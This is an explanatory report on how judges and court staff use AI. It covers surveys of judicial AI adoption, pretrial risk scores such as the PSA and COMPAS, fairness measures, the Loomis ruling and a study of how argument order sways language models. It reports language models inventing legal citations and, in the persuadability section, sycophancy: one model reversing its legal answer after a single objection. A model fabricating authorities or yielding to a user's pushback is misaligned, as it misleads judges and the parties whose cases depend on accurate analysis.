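# Communication between judges, court staff and AI systems, and the limits of relying on AI in judicial decisions

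## How courts decide and where AI enters the work

Judges in many countries now use two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Statistical tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or to offend again. Chatbots and legal research products answer questions about the law, summarise case files and draft text. The judge still signs the decision, but much of what the judge reads beforehand comes from court staff, and AI now produces some of that material. Whether this changes the decision, and whether anyone would notice, depends a good deal on which tasks the AI did.

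### The stages of a decision

A judge deciding a case has to find the facts, identify the law that governs them, apply that law, choose an outcome and write reasons. In a dispute over a rental deposit, the facts are the state of the flat on the day the tenant left. The law is the statute on what a landlord may deduct and the earlier court decisions (precedents) that interpret it. Applying the law means deciding whether a stained carpet counts as ordinary wear. The outcome is a sum of money, and the judge explains it to the landlord in a page or two of reasons.

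In practice the stages overlap. A precedent can make a neglected fact important, so the judge has to return to the evidence. Judges also sometimes discover that their conclusion does not hold up when they try to write the reasons for it, which is one reason it matters who writes them.

Few judges do all of this alone. A judge's office, including the law clerks, interns and assistants who research and draft for the judge, is called chambers. In US federal courts, law clerks are typically recent law graduates who stay for a year or two. They read the parties' papers, research the law, write the judge a memo and often draft the opinion. Interns, usually law students, do smaller pieces of the same work. Many state trial judges have no clerk of their own and share research attorneys, staff lawyers who do similar work. In criminal cases, pretrial officers interview people after arrest, check their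 records and report to the judge who decides whether to release them before trial.

Much of this work is repetitive. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, describes judges who spend hours on electronic files of hundreds of pages that differ in only a few features, and who then write almost identical judgments. The description comes from IBM, which has a commercial interest in selling a solution, but Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, endorses it. The paper also distinguishes AI that assists with judging from AI that manages the court (by routing cases, for example) or deals with the public (by translating, or by guiding people without a lawyer). An error in the research or the summary of the evidence can change who wins a case, whereas a routing error may delay it.

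### Risk assessment tools and language models

A risk assessment tool is a statistical tool that uses facts about a defendant to estimate the chance that they will miss court or reoffend. Its developers study the records of people whom courts released in the past. They identify facts associated with missed court dates or new arrests, such as age, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings, and assign each a number of points. For a new defendant, a pretrial officer or a court database supplies the facts, and the tool adds up the points to give a score, such as 4 out of 6. The score is based on how people with similar records behaved, not on an inquiry into this defendant's plans or character.

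A language model is an AI system that writes answers, summaries and drafts on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Developers train a model on large amounts of text, adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Further training shapes its output into useful replies. To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats.

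That procedure does not include looking up cases, so a model can produce a well-formed citation, with two names, a volume, a court and a year, for a case that no court decided. Content that a language model invents and presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. The main technical remedy is retrieval, in which the system first searches a fixed set of documents, such as a database of decided cases, and gives the passages it finds to the language model, which answers from them. Legal research companies such as Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis build their AI products this way on their own databases. Retrieval makes it much more likely that a cited case exists, but the model can still misstate what the case decided.

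Ferrari and colleagues call the forecasting systems predictive AI and the writing systems generative AI. A judge checking a risk score has one number and a list of inputs to review, but a two-page summary of a 400-page transcript involves hundreds of small choices about what to leave out, and the judge has no list of those choices.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving other information its due weight. Over-reliance is narrower and easier to measure. It means following wrong machine advice on a question one would have answered correctly alone. Dependence applies to the court as an institution, and means that the court can no longer do its work, or check its tools, without those tools. Over-reliance and dependence can occur separately, since a judge can over-rely on a tool on the first day of using it, and a court can become dependent on a tool that is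 hardly ever wrong.

### One motion, from upload to appeal

Material from either kind of system goes to the staff, then to the judge, and then to the parties and, if one of them appeals, to a higher court. Some judges use the tool directly instead of going through staff.

In Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas for more than twenty years, told the Washington Post how he would use an AI tool on a motion for summary judgment, which asks the court to decide a case before trial. A US judge may grant the motion only if the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Such motions can come with volumes of evidence, including transcripts of sworn testimony that lawyers took outside court. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, Rodriguez would upload all of it and ask the tool to identify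 statements that appear discriminatory.

Suppose a law clerk uploads the transcripts and the tool returns six remarks with page numbers. If the tool made up one of them, the clerk will discover this by checking the page. A seventh remark that the tool missed is harder to catch, because the clerk will find it only by reading the transcripts, which is the work the upload was meant to save.

The clerk then tells the judge in a memo that the record contains six remarks about age, none by the manager who dismissed the plaintiff. The judge receives the tool's list as a statement from a trusted colleague. Unless the clerk adds a note, the judge cannot tell which sentences rest on the clerk's own reading and which on the tool's output.

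The judge grants the motion, and the parties receive an order with reasons. They know the evidence well and may spot a mistake in the order, but they do not see what somebody typed into the tool or what it returned. If the plaintiff appeals, the appeal court will consider the motion afresh, but on the same record and guided largely by the lawyers' briefs. A remark that the tool missed and the plaintiff's lawyer never quoted can therefore go unnoticed in both courts. An appeal is an even weaker check after a full trial, because US appeal courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong.

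AI-generated text also reaches judges through the parties' filings, so a court that bans AI from chambers will still have to deal with it. The Supreme Court of South Korea surveyed 360 judges in civil, family and administrative cases in October 2026, and The Korea Times, in *About 80% of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026), reported that 196 of them had seen citations of precedents that do not exist. The newspaper gives this as 80.7%, which implies a base of about 243 judges, so the share of all judges surveyed may be lower.

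### What judges say they do with it

Rodriguez uses AI to produce a timeline of a case before a hearing, which he says would take his clerks between half an hour and an hour. He may also ask it to suggest questions for a lawyer or find weak points in a plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, uses a tool from the start-up Learned Hand to find the controlling authorities on a point of California law. Her court is running a one-year pilot of the tool, limited to certain civil motions. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

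Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho moved to a civil court in São Paulo in 2025, assuming he would need AI to get through the volume of cases. He told Galf, for *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (2026), that he had worked out the routine for using it openly with his team and keeps insisting they check everything.

Rodriguez, Jessner and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told Wu that they decide first and let the tool draft afterwards. The 13 early adopters whom the National Center for State Courts interviewed for *Judicial use of generative AI* in late 2025 all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". That division between judge and tool is mostly clear for drafting. Patterson, however, also described asking a tool to analyse the law on the basis of the parties' pleadings and getting an answer on whether a position is good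 law. This analysis comes before the decision and touches the stage at which a judge applies law to facts, so a judge can make the final decision and still have taken a good part of the analysis from the tool.

### How many judges use AI

These accounts come from enthusiasts. The best evidence about ordinary practice is a survey of US federal judges by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Linna said it was the first survey he and his co-authors know of to draw a random sample of these judges. Rodriguez is a co-author, but only the Northwestern researchers could see how each judge answered.

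The team listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and picked 502 at random, taking the same proportion from each group. In December 2025 it sent them a questionnaire that takes about five minutes, and 112 (22.3%) answered. Of these respondents, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work. Only 22.4% of respondents used them weekly or daily, while 19.6% used them monthly, 19.6% rarely and 38.4% never.

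The headline figure is somewhat uncertain. When a later question asked respondents what they used AI for, 50.9% chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. Depending on the question, somewhere between half and three-fifths of the respondents use AI, many of them only occasionally.

Judges used legal products more than general chatbots: 38.4% had used Westlaw's AI research features and 28.6% had used ChatGPT. Among the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, the most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents that go on file in a case, 4.5% used it to inform decisions, and two (1.8%) used it to make them.

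Judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, with legal research at 39.8% and document review at 16.7%. Jaitley and colleagues think these figures are more likely too low than too high, because judges may not know whether their clerks are using AI, and several respondents wrote that they did not know. One judge reported that a clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI-written memo cited eleven cases, ten of which were fake.

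Among the judges, 7.4% permitted and encouraged AI use in chambers, 25.9% permitted it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, 20.4% formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy. These categories are only a rough guide to each judge's actual rules. One judge in the most permissive group firmly forbids AI-generated content in orders and opinions, while one who "formally prohibited" AI lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw. Most of the judges (61.1%) either had not been offered AI training by their court's administration or were not sure whether they had been.

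Of the 502 judges surveyed, 112 replied. Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error for the whole sample at 9 points either way. That covers chance variation in sampling, but not the possibility that the 390 judges who did not reply differ from those who did. The true share of AI users among the 502 would be about 14% if none of the 390 used AI and about 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey data cannot show where between them the true share lies. Comparisons between types of judge are less reliable. Bankruptcy judges reported weekly or daily use more than twice as often as district judges (32.2% against 13.9%), but with 31 and 43 answers the margins are around 15 points each. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to support any conclusion about appeal courts.

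The survey is also a year old, and some of the low use it found reflects a lack of access. Several judges wrote that their district had no approved tools yet.

The evidence for US state courts is weaker. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports that 17% of 443 judges and court professionals surveyed in early 2025 said their court was using generative AI. The following year's survey, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), had only 116 respondents and comes from the research arm of a company that sells legal AI. About half of the judges and law clerks surveyed used AI for legal research. Just over 10% of all respondents said their court had built AI into its operations, and most users relied on public products such as ChatGPT. The questions in the two surveys differed, so the lower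 figure in 2026 does not mean that courts' use of AI fell. The 2026 results do suggest that AI is entering these courts mainly through individuals, before the courts themselves have decided to adopt it.

Brazil's courts have adopted AI much more widely. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which administers the country's courts, counted 157 AI projects in 43 courts in its *Mapeamento de projetos e iniciativas de inteligência artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). The CNJ's latest survey of judges found that 84% use AI at work, up from 13.3% in 2024, according to Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Questionnaires went to 1,041 judges, but Veja gives no response rate. The tasks also differ from the American ones. Among the Brazilian users, 67.3% use AI to draft case documents and 66.1% to summarise case files, but only a little over a third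 use it for legal research.

In a survey of Brazilian judges, 97.1% said they always review what AI tools produce. This figure is self-reported, and Brazil has 83 million pending cases and about 19,000 judges, or more than 4,000 cases per judge. The parties can seldom check, because 62.1% of the judges who use AI never disclose it in their documents and 5.5% always do.

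## Risk scores: what the number tells a judge

A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial may receive a page with a few numbers and a recommendation. Getting from the defendant's record to that recommendation takes several steps, some of which rely on cutoffs that people chose. Two American tools illustrate these steps. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool with published scoring rules. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that courts and prison services use at several stages of a case. Its maker, equivant (formerly Northpointe), treats the weights in the formula as a trade secret.

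### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The PSA uses the person's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal record to estimate how likely the person is to miss a court hearing, to be arrested again, and to be arrested again for a violent offence. Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) includes only the adult record.

The points come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. For a person with facts x₁ to xₖ and a probability p of, say, missing court, the equation is

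log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Converting each b from a logarithm gives an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means the fact doubles the odds if everything else stays the same. The PSA's developers rounded these ratios to make scoring easier and the tool more widely applicable, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). The PSA total is a simplification because it adds points, whereas the equation multiplies odds ratios.

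Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting while an earlier charge is still pending. He has one conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), missed one hearing last year and has never had a jail or prison sentence. He gets these points under the tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from the organisation that publishes the tool's rules:

| Fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
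|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Reported result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

The last row comes from a conversion table. He has two of the four points required for the violence flag. If he were 23, his new-arrest score would be 4 instead of 5. If instead the prosecutor dropped the pending charge, his new-arrest score would fall to 3, but his missed-hearing score would stay at 4, because three points and four points both convert to a score of 4.

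A defence lawyer can do the same sum and catch a wrong entry. Under the organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022), every report must show the person's result on all nine factors, and courts may not merge the three scores into one. Someone can be quite likely to miss a hearing and very unlikely to hurt anybody, and a combined number would hide that.

COMPAS is built similarly, but less of it is public. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), which Northpointe wrote for the officials who use the tool, gives the formula for the violence score without the weights. The software multiplies five components by their weights and adds them up: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of breaking supervision rules. Age matters a great deal. In one of the guide's examples, a 51-year-old who was first arrested at 33 and has five past arrests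 for assault, weapons and similar offences scores 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8.

Even the number of inputs has caused confusion. After a journal article counted 137, equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has six and that most of the others concern needs, a separate part of the assessment that covers matters such as housing. The guide lists 28 questionnaire items for the violence score alone, so an "input" probably combines several answers. For the separate pretrial score, the researchers started with 38 candidate variables, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019).

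COMPAS ranks a person from 1 to 10 by comparing their raw score with those of a norm group, a sample of people whom agencies assessed earlier. The rank shows which tenth of the group the score falls into. The agency using the tool can choose the norm group. Ranks 1 to 4 are "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high", so roughly three in ten people in the norm group are rated high risk, whether the group as a whole reoffends often or rarely.

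A PSA score of 5 or a COMPAS rank of 8 is a position on a scale, not a probability. To estimate a probability, researchers have to follow people with that score and count how many are, for example, rearrested. Sharon Lansing did this for COMPAS in a 2012 study for New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services. Police rearrested 9.1% of the people in the lowest tenth and 64.1% of those in the highest. By label, the rates were 16.9% for low risk, 32.7% for medium and 53.8% for high, so nearly half of the people labeled high risk had no new arrest during the study.

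The last step turns the scores into advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula combined the three PSA scores with considerations such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024). It recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, a signed promise to return. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting record, and could accept, modify or ignore the advice, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, each local system must write its own table matching scores to release conditions. The same defendant with the same scores can therefore get different recommendations in neighbouring counties.

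### What the score leaves out

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, use a simple notation for the difference between a tool's prediction and a judge's. Y is the event to predict, such as a new arrest. X stands for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. The machine's prediction depends only on those:

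Ŷ_M = f(X)

The human judge's prediction depends on more:

Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε)

U stands for case-specific facts missing from the data, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. The term ε is noise, meaning cues that carry little or no information, such as the defendant's manner in court or the judge's own tiredness. The functions f and g describe how the tool and the judge, respectively, turn information into a prediction. For most current tools, f is a traditional statistical formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world application of more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The judge's decision, D, involves more than prediction, because a judge may also have to consider punishment or deterrence.

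The judge's informational advantage comes from U, but U and ε both reach the judge as impressions in a courtroom. Remorse, for example, belongs in U if remorseful defendants reoffend less, and in ε if they do not. A judge who rarely learns what happened to the people released has little chance to find out which is true.

To use U well, the judge also has to know what is already in X. Suppose the current charge is an ordinary assault. The PSA's violence flag already includes it, at two of the four points needed, so a judge who sees the flag and then gives the assault extra weight counts it twice. COMPAS leaves the current offence out of its violence score because Northpointe's researchers found that it did not help predict later violence in general. Domestic and sexual assault are exceptions, and the company recommends separate tools for them. A judge who adds the ordinary assault to a COMPAS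 score counts it only once, but gives weight to a fact that the company's own data did not support as a predictor.

A risk score can also leave out the reason for a fact it counts. The PSA counts a missed hearing if the court issued a warrant or something similar in response, but none of its nine factors covers why the person was absent. The 21-year-old may have been in hospital. A judge who sees a score of 4 can give the absence less weight only if they know that the score includes it but not the reason.

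The outcome a risk score predicts is only partly observed. Studies of reoffending usually count new arrests or convictions, which depend on what victims report and how much policing an area gets. Stanford Law School notes that researchers in the Michigan study behind the COMPAS pretrial score could miss felonies that unsupervised defendants committed outside the county. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more trust in studies of missed hearings, which depend less on police resources.

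### What "high risk" means

Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and 100 of them reoffend. A tool had labelled 200 of the 1,000 as high risk, and 60 of those 200 reoffend. The other 140, or 70% of those labelled high risk, do not. But the 60 who do are 60% of all the people who reoffend. A defence lawyer could correctly quote the 70% and a vendor the 60%.

The high-risk label is informative, since 30% of the people who have it reoffend, compared with 5% of those without it (40 out of 800). Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the tool is right about 820 people, while a tool that labelled nobody high risk would be right about 900.

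Underneath the label is a score, and somebody chose the point on it where "high" begins. Suppose the same tool would give these results at three different cut-offs:

| People labelled high risk | Of these, reoffend | Of these, do not | Reoffenders without the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 65 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 140 | 40 |
| 400 | 70 | 330 | 30 |

Labelling 200 people high risk instead of 100 catches 25 more people who reoffend and adds 75 who do not. Going from 200 to 400 catches only 10 more and adds 190 who do not. If the court detains everyone with the label, that second increase means jailing nineteen people who would not have reoffended to stop each one who would have. Whether this is worth it depends on how serious the likely crime is and how much harm a few weeks in jail does to someone who may lose a job or a home. No one can settle that from the data alone, so Dyevre and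 Shahvaroughi treat the choice of cut-off as a normative question. Whoever set the cut-off has already decided what ratio is acceptable, and a judge who receives only the words "high risk" cannot tell what that ratio is.

### Ranking people and getting the rate right

Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which covers all cut-offs, because any single one is open to argument. The curve plots the share of reoffenders the tool flags against the share of non-reoffenders it flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Joining the points for the table's three cut-offs with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.73.

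Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, with AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. Given one defendant who failed and one who did not, such a tool would rate the one who failed as higher risk between 64% and 73% of the time. For nine tools used in sentencing, studies with more than 500 people gave values from 0.57 to 0.75. Northpointe's guide describes 0.70 to 0.75 as "moderate to strong" accuracy, which is generous because a tool in that range ranks 25% to 30% of such pairs incorrectly.

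AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. If a tool halved everyone's estimated chance of reoffending, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but every estimate would be wrong. Calibration measures whether the estimates match actual rates. In a well-calibrated tool, about 10% of the people with an estimated chance of 10% go on to reoffend. In the New York study, expected and actual rearrest rates were close across the ten ranks. Very few validation studies report calibration measures, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This is a serious gap because a judge with one defendant has nobody to rank and needs to know the rate at which people with that defendant's score reoffend.

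### Why fairness measures conflict

In May 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that COMPAS was far more likely to misjudge Black defendants as higher risk than it was white defendants, and more likely to misjudge white defendants as low risk than it was Black defendants. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* defended the tool by citing predictive parity, meaning that people with the same label reoffend at the same rate regardless of group.

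Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose the tool from the example, which labelled 200 people high risk, scores another 1,000 people from a group in which 200 reoffend instead of 100. Suppose also that it again labels 60% of the reoffenders high risk, and that 30% of the people it labels again reoffend. It then labels 120 reoffenders, and since they are 30% of everyone labelled, it labels 400 people in total, 280 of them wrongly. That is 35% of the 800 people in this group who would not reoffend, compared with 140 out of 900, or about 16%, in the original group.

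The tool could bring the 35% down to 16% while still finding 120 reoffenders, but then about 49% of the people it labelled in the second group would reoffend. The words "high risk" would mean a 30% chance for a defendant from one group and a 49% chance for a defendant from the other. The relation behind this is

false positive rate = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

where p is the share of the group that reoffends (the base rate), v is the share of labelled people who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels. If p differs between two groups, then v, t and the false positive rate cannot all be equal, unless the tool never labels anyone wrongly.

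Better engineering can reduce errors, but someone still has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups in most of 11 studies, though three reported worse performance for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this finding is based on predictive parity, and that comparing error rates might have given a different result. The base rates also come from arrests or convictions, so unequal policing can explain part of the difference between groups.

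### Loomis and the written warning

The leading American ruling on how much a sentencing judge needs to know about these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors alleged that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included a COMPAS chart showing high risk on all three of its scales, along with a caution that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still relied on the scores in arguing for a sentence, and the judge named them among the reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis received consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

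On appeal, Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula, that a score built on other people's records denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his history in the COMPAS report, that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence, and that including gender made the predictions more accurate. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, checking the report protects a defendant against errors in X, the input data, but not against errors in f, the formula. A defendant whose report lists two arrests too many can have them corrected, but cannot work out whether they changed the score.

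The court did set limits. A judge may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective. The judge must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must list the limitations in writing and should give the judge five cautions:

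- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool uses a national comparison sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
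- The developers intended the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The trial judge had said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the court accepted this, although the claim cannot be tested. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. Abrahamson would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

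None of the five cautions includes a number. A judge who reads them learns that the score has faults, but not whether "high" means a 30% or a 60% chance of rearrest, which would be more useful in deciding how much weight to give the score. The caution about groups is also easy to misread as meaning that the score has no bearing on the individual. Any estimate of what a person will do, including one a judge makes without a tool, draws on experience of other people.

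*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether the Wisconsin warning changes decisions. The researchers recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and used fifty past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to a summary by the research network Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the likelihood of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who did reoffend. A person's estimate can change without changing their decision if it stays on the same side of their cut-off for granting bail.

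Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that putting the warning in plainer language and adding that the machine's accuracy was low made essentially no difference. The warning also did not affect bail decisions when participants saw the machine's prediction from the start, instead of first deciding without it. These results do not support the assumption that a written list of faults helps people use the score better. However, the participants were not judges, and they decided on bail, whereas *Loomis* concerned sentencing, so the experiment does not show how a trained judge would respond.

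Only a much stronger intervention had a clear effect. When the researchers gave participants feedback, rewarded correct answers and added strong graphical warnings, participants followed the machine's advice less often. However, they became less likely to follow it in the cases where it was closer to the truth.

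## Questions put to language models and how wording changes the answer

A language model accepts whatever a judge or clerk types, whereas the PSA uses the same nine facts about every defendant and always gives the same scores for the same facts. Two judges with the same legal problem are likely to word it differently and mention different facts, and they may get different answers. A judge who asks the same question twice may also get different answers.

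### From the question to the answer

The prompt is the text that goes into a language model, and it usually contains more than the judge's question. The company behind the product typically adds standing instructions, which the judge normally does not see. The prompt also includes earlier messages from the same conversation and any passages the system has retrieved. The model writes its answer from all of this.

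The result can change at any of these steps. In the dispute over the stained carpet, searches for "carpet stain" and "ordinary wear" can return different cases. The writing also involves chance, because the model picks among several likely next pieces of text. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" has 30% at the point where the answer commits to one side, about three in ten identical queries will get a "no", followed by reasons that read as smoothly as those for "yes". Even when the randomness is turned down, a small change in wording can still change the answer. Developers also update their models, so a clerk who repeats a March query in September may be using a different model under the same product name.

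### What the question leaves out

Suppose a judge types, "Can a landlord keep the deposit because of a stained carpet?" The model has to fill several gaps to answer.

| Missing from the question | What the model may assume | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The state | A large state, or a blend of several | A Texas landlord has 30 days to return a deposit, a California landlord 21 |
| The date | Today's law | An older version of the statute may govern the tenancy |
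| The stage of the case | That the judge wants to know who is right | On summary judgment, that is not yet the question |
| The burden of proof | Nothing in particular | If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden loses |
| The lease and the carpet | A standard lease, a fairly new carpet | A twenty-year-old carpet may have had no value left |

A law clerk who gets the same short question has the file and knows which state the court is in. The judge knows these things too and can easily forget to include them in a prompt to a language model. Unless the reply includes a question about the missing fact or states the assumption used, an answer based on California's deadline looks just like one based on Texas's.

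The wording of a question can also assume an answer to a point the parties dispute. For example, "How much may the landlord deduct for the damage to the carpet?" assumes that a stain on the carpet is damage and not ordinary wear.

### How argument moves the answer

When a judge asks a question, the parties have usually argued about it already. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much the quality of such arguments affects a model's decision. The study used 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so competent judges had disagreed and the researchers had no agreed correct answers. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, spread evenly across both sides of every case.

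Another 20 model configurations acted as judges. They varied in size and in how much "reasoning" text they generated to work through a problem before answering. Each judge model received the facts, the central legal question and one argument from each side, and had to decide as a court in that country would. The study ran 24,000 such trials.

Each advocate model appeared at random on either side, so a judge model that paid no attention to the quality of the arguments would let each of them win about half the time. Persuadability is the distance from that half:

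p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins against each other and n is the number of trials between them. If one wins 75 of 100, p is 0.25.

All 20 configurations were persuadable to some extent. Depending on the judge model, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time against the weakest.

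Judges should respond to good arguments, so these figures do not by themselves show a fault. Legal content had some effect on the judge models. An advocate model given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups, mostly by small margins. But the judge models also responded to features that lawyers seem to value less. GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive advocate to the judge models, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

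The order of the arguments should not affect a legal decision. When Suttle and Lillis reversed it, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some of these changes reflect ordinary inconsistency. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer only 89% of the time when it was given no arguments. A model with that rate will give different answers in roughly 11% to 20% of repeat queries, so the order may not have caused its 11% of reversals. The effect of order is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time but switched in 18% of the reversed trials.

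Larger commercial models were mostly less persuadable than smaller ones from the same company. Most of the large commercial models were less persuadable when they used more reasoning, while several of the small ones were more persuadable, but hardly any of these differences were statistically significant. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, a small model, had the lowest average persuadability score, but it also changed its decision in 58% of trials when the order changed. Its score was probably low because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so a court that chose a model on this measure alone could end up with one of the worst.

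### Pasting in one side's brief

In a further experiment, each judge model first decided the case on the facts alone. The researchers then gave it an argument for the opposite result and no argument from the other side. In a fresh conversation, the large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI switched in 7% to 19% of trials, while the models with downloadable weights switched in 72% to 93%. A court may well prefer downloadable models for security, since it can run them on its own computers.

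The results changed when the model's first answer stayed in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, switched answers in 55% of trials, up from 11%, while GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning switched in 11%, down from 17%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's result to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. A judge who tested Claude by asking the same question several times would have found it very stable, but could then have reversed its answer with a single objection.

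A judge who uploads the moving party's brief and asks whether it is right is doing much the same as the researchers did. Judges can easily fall into this habit because that brief arrives first, often weeks before the reply. It helps to wait for both briefs, or to ask twice in separate conversations with the order of the briefs swapped and treat a changed answer as a sign that the question is close. Neither step removes the advantage of the better-written brief, which is likely to hurt a tenant without a lawyer who faces a landlord's law firm.

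The study deliberately used hard cases, so the effects should be smaller where the law is clear. Most of the models it tested date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The study also did not compare the models with human judges, so it does not show that models are easier to sway than judges.

### The meaning of "landscaping"

Some questions depend much less on the case file. The best-known example comes from *Snell v. United Specialty*, a 2024 insurance case in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. James Snell, a landscaper whose policy covered claims arising from "landscaping", was sued over a ground-level trampoline he had installed, and his insurer refused to defend him. Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Using ChatGPT to Interpret Insurance Policies* recounts that the trial court ruled for the insurer and the appeals court affirmed. Judge Kevin Newsom joined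 the majority in full but wrote a separate concurring opinion about his use of ChatGPT.

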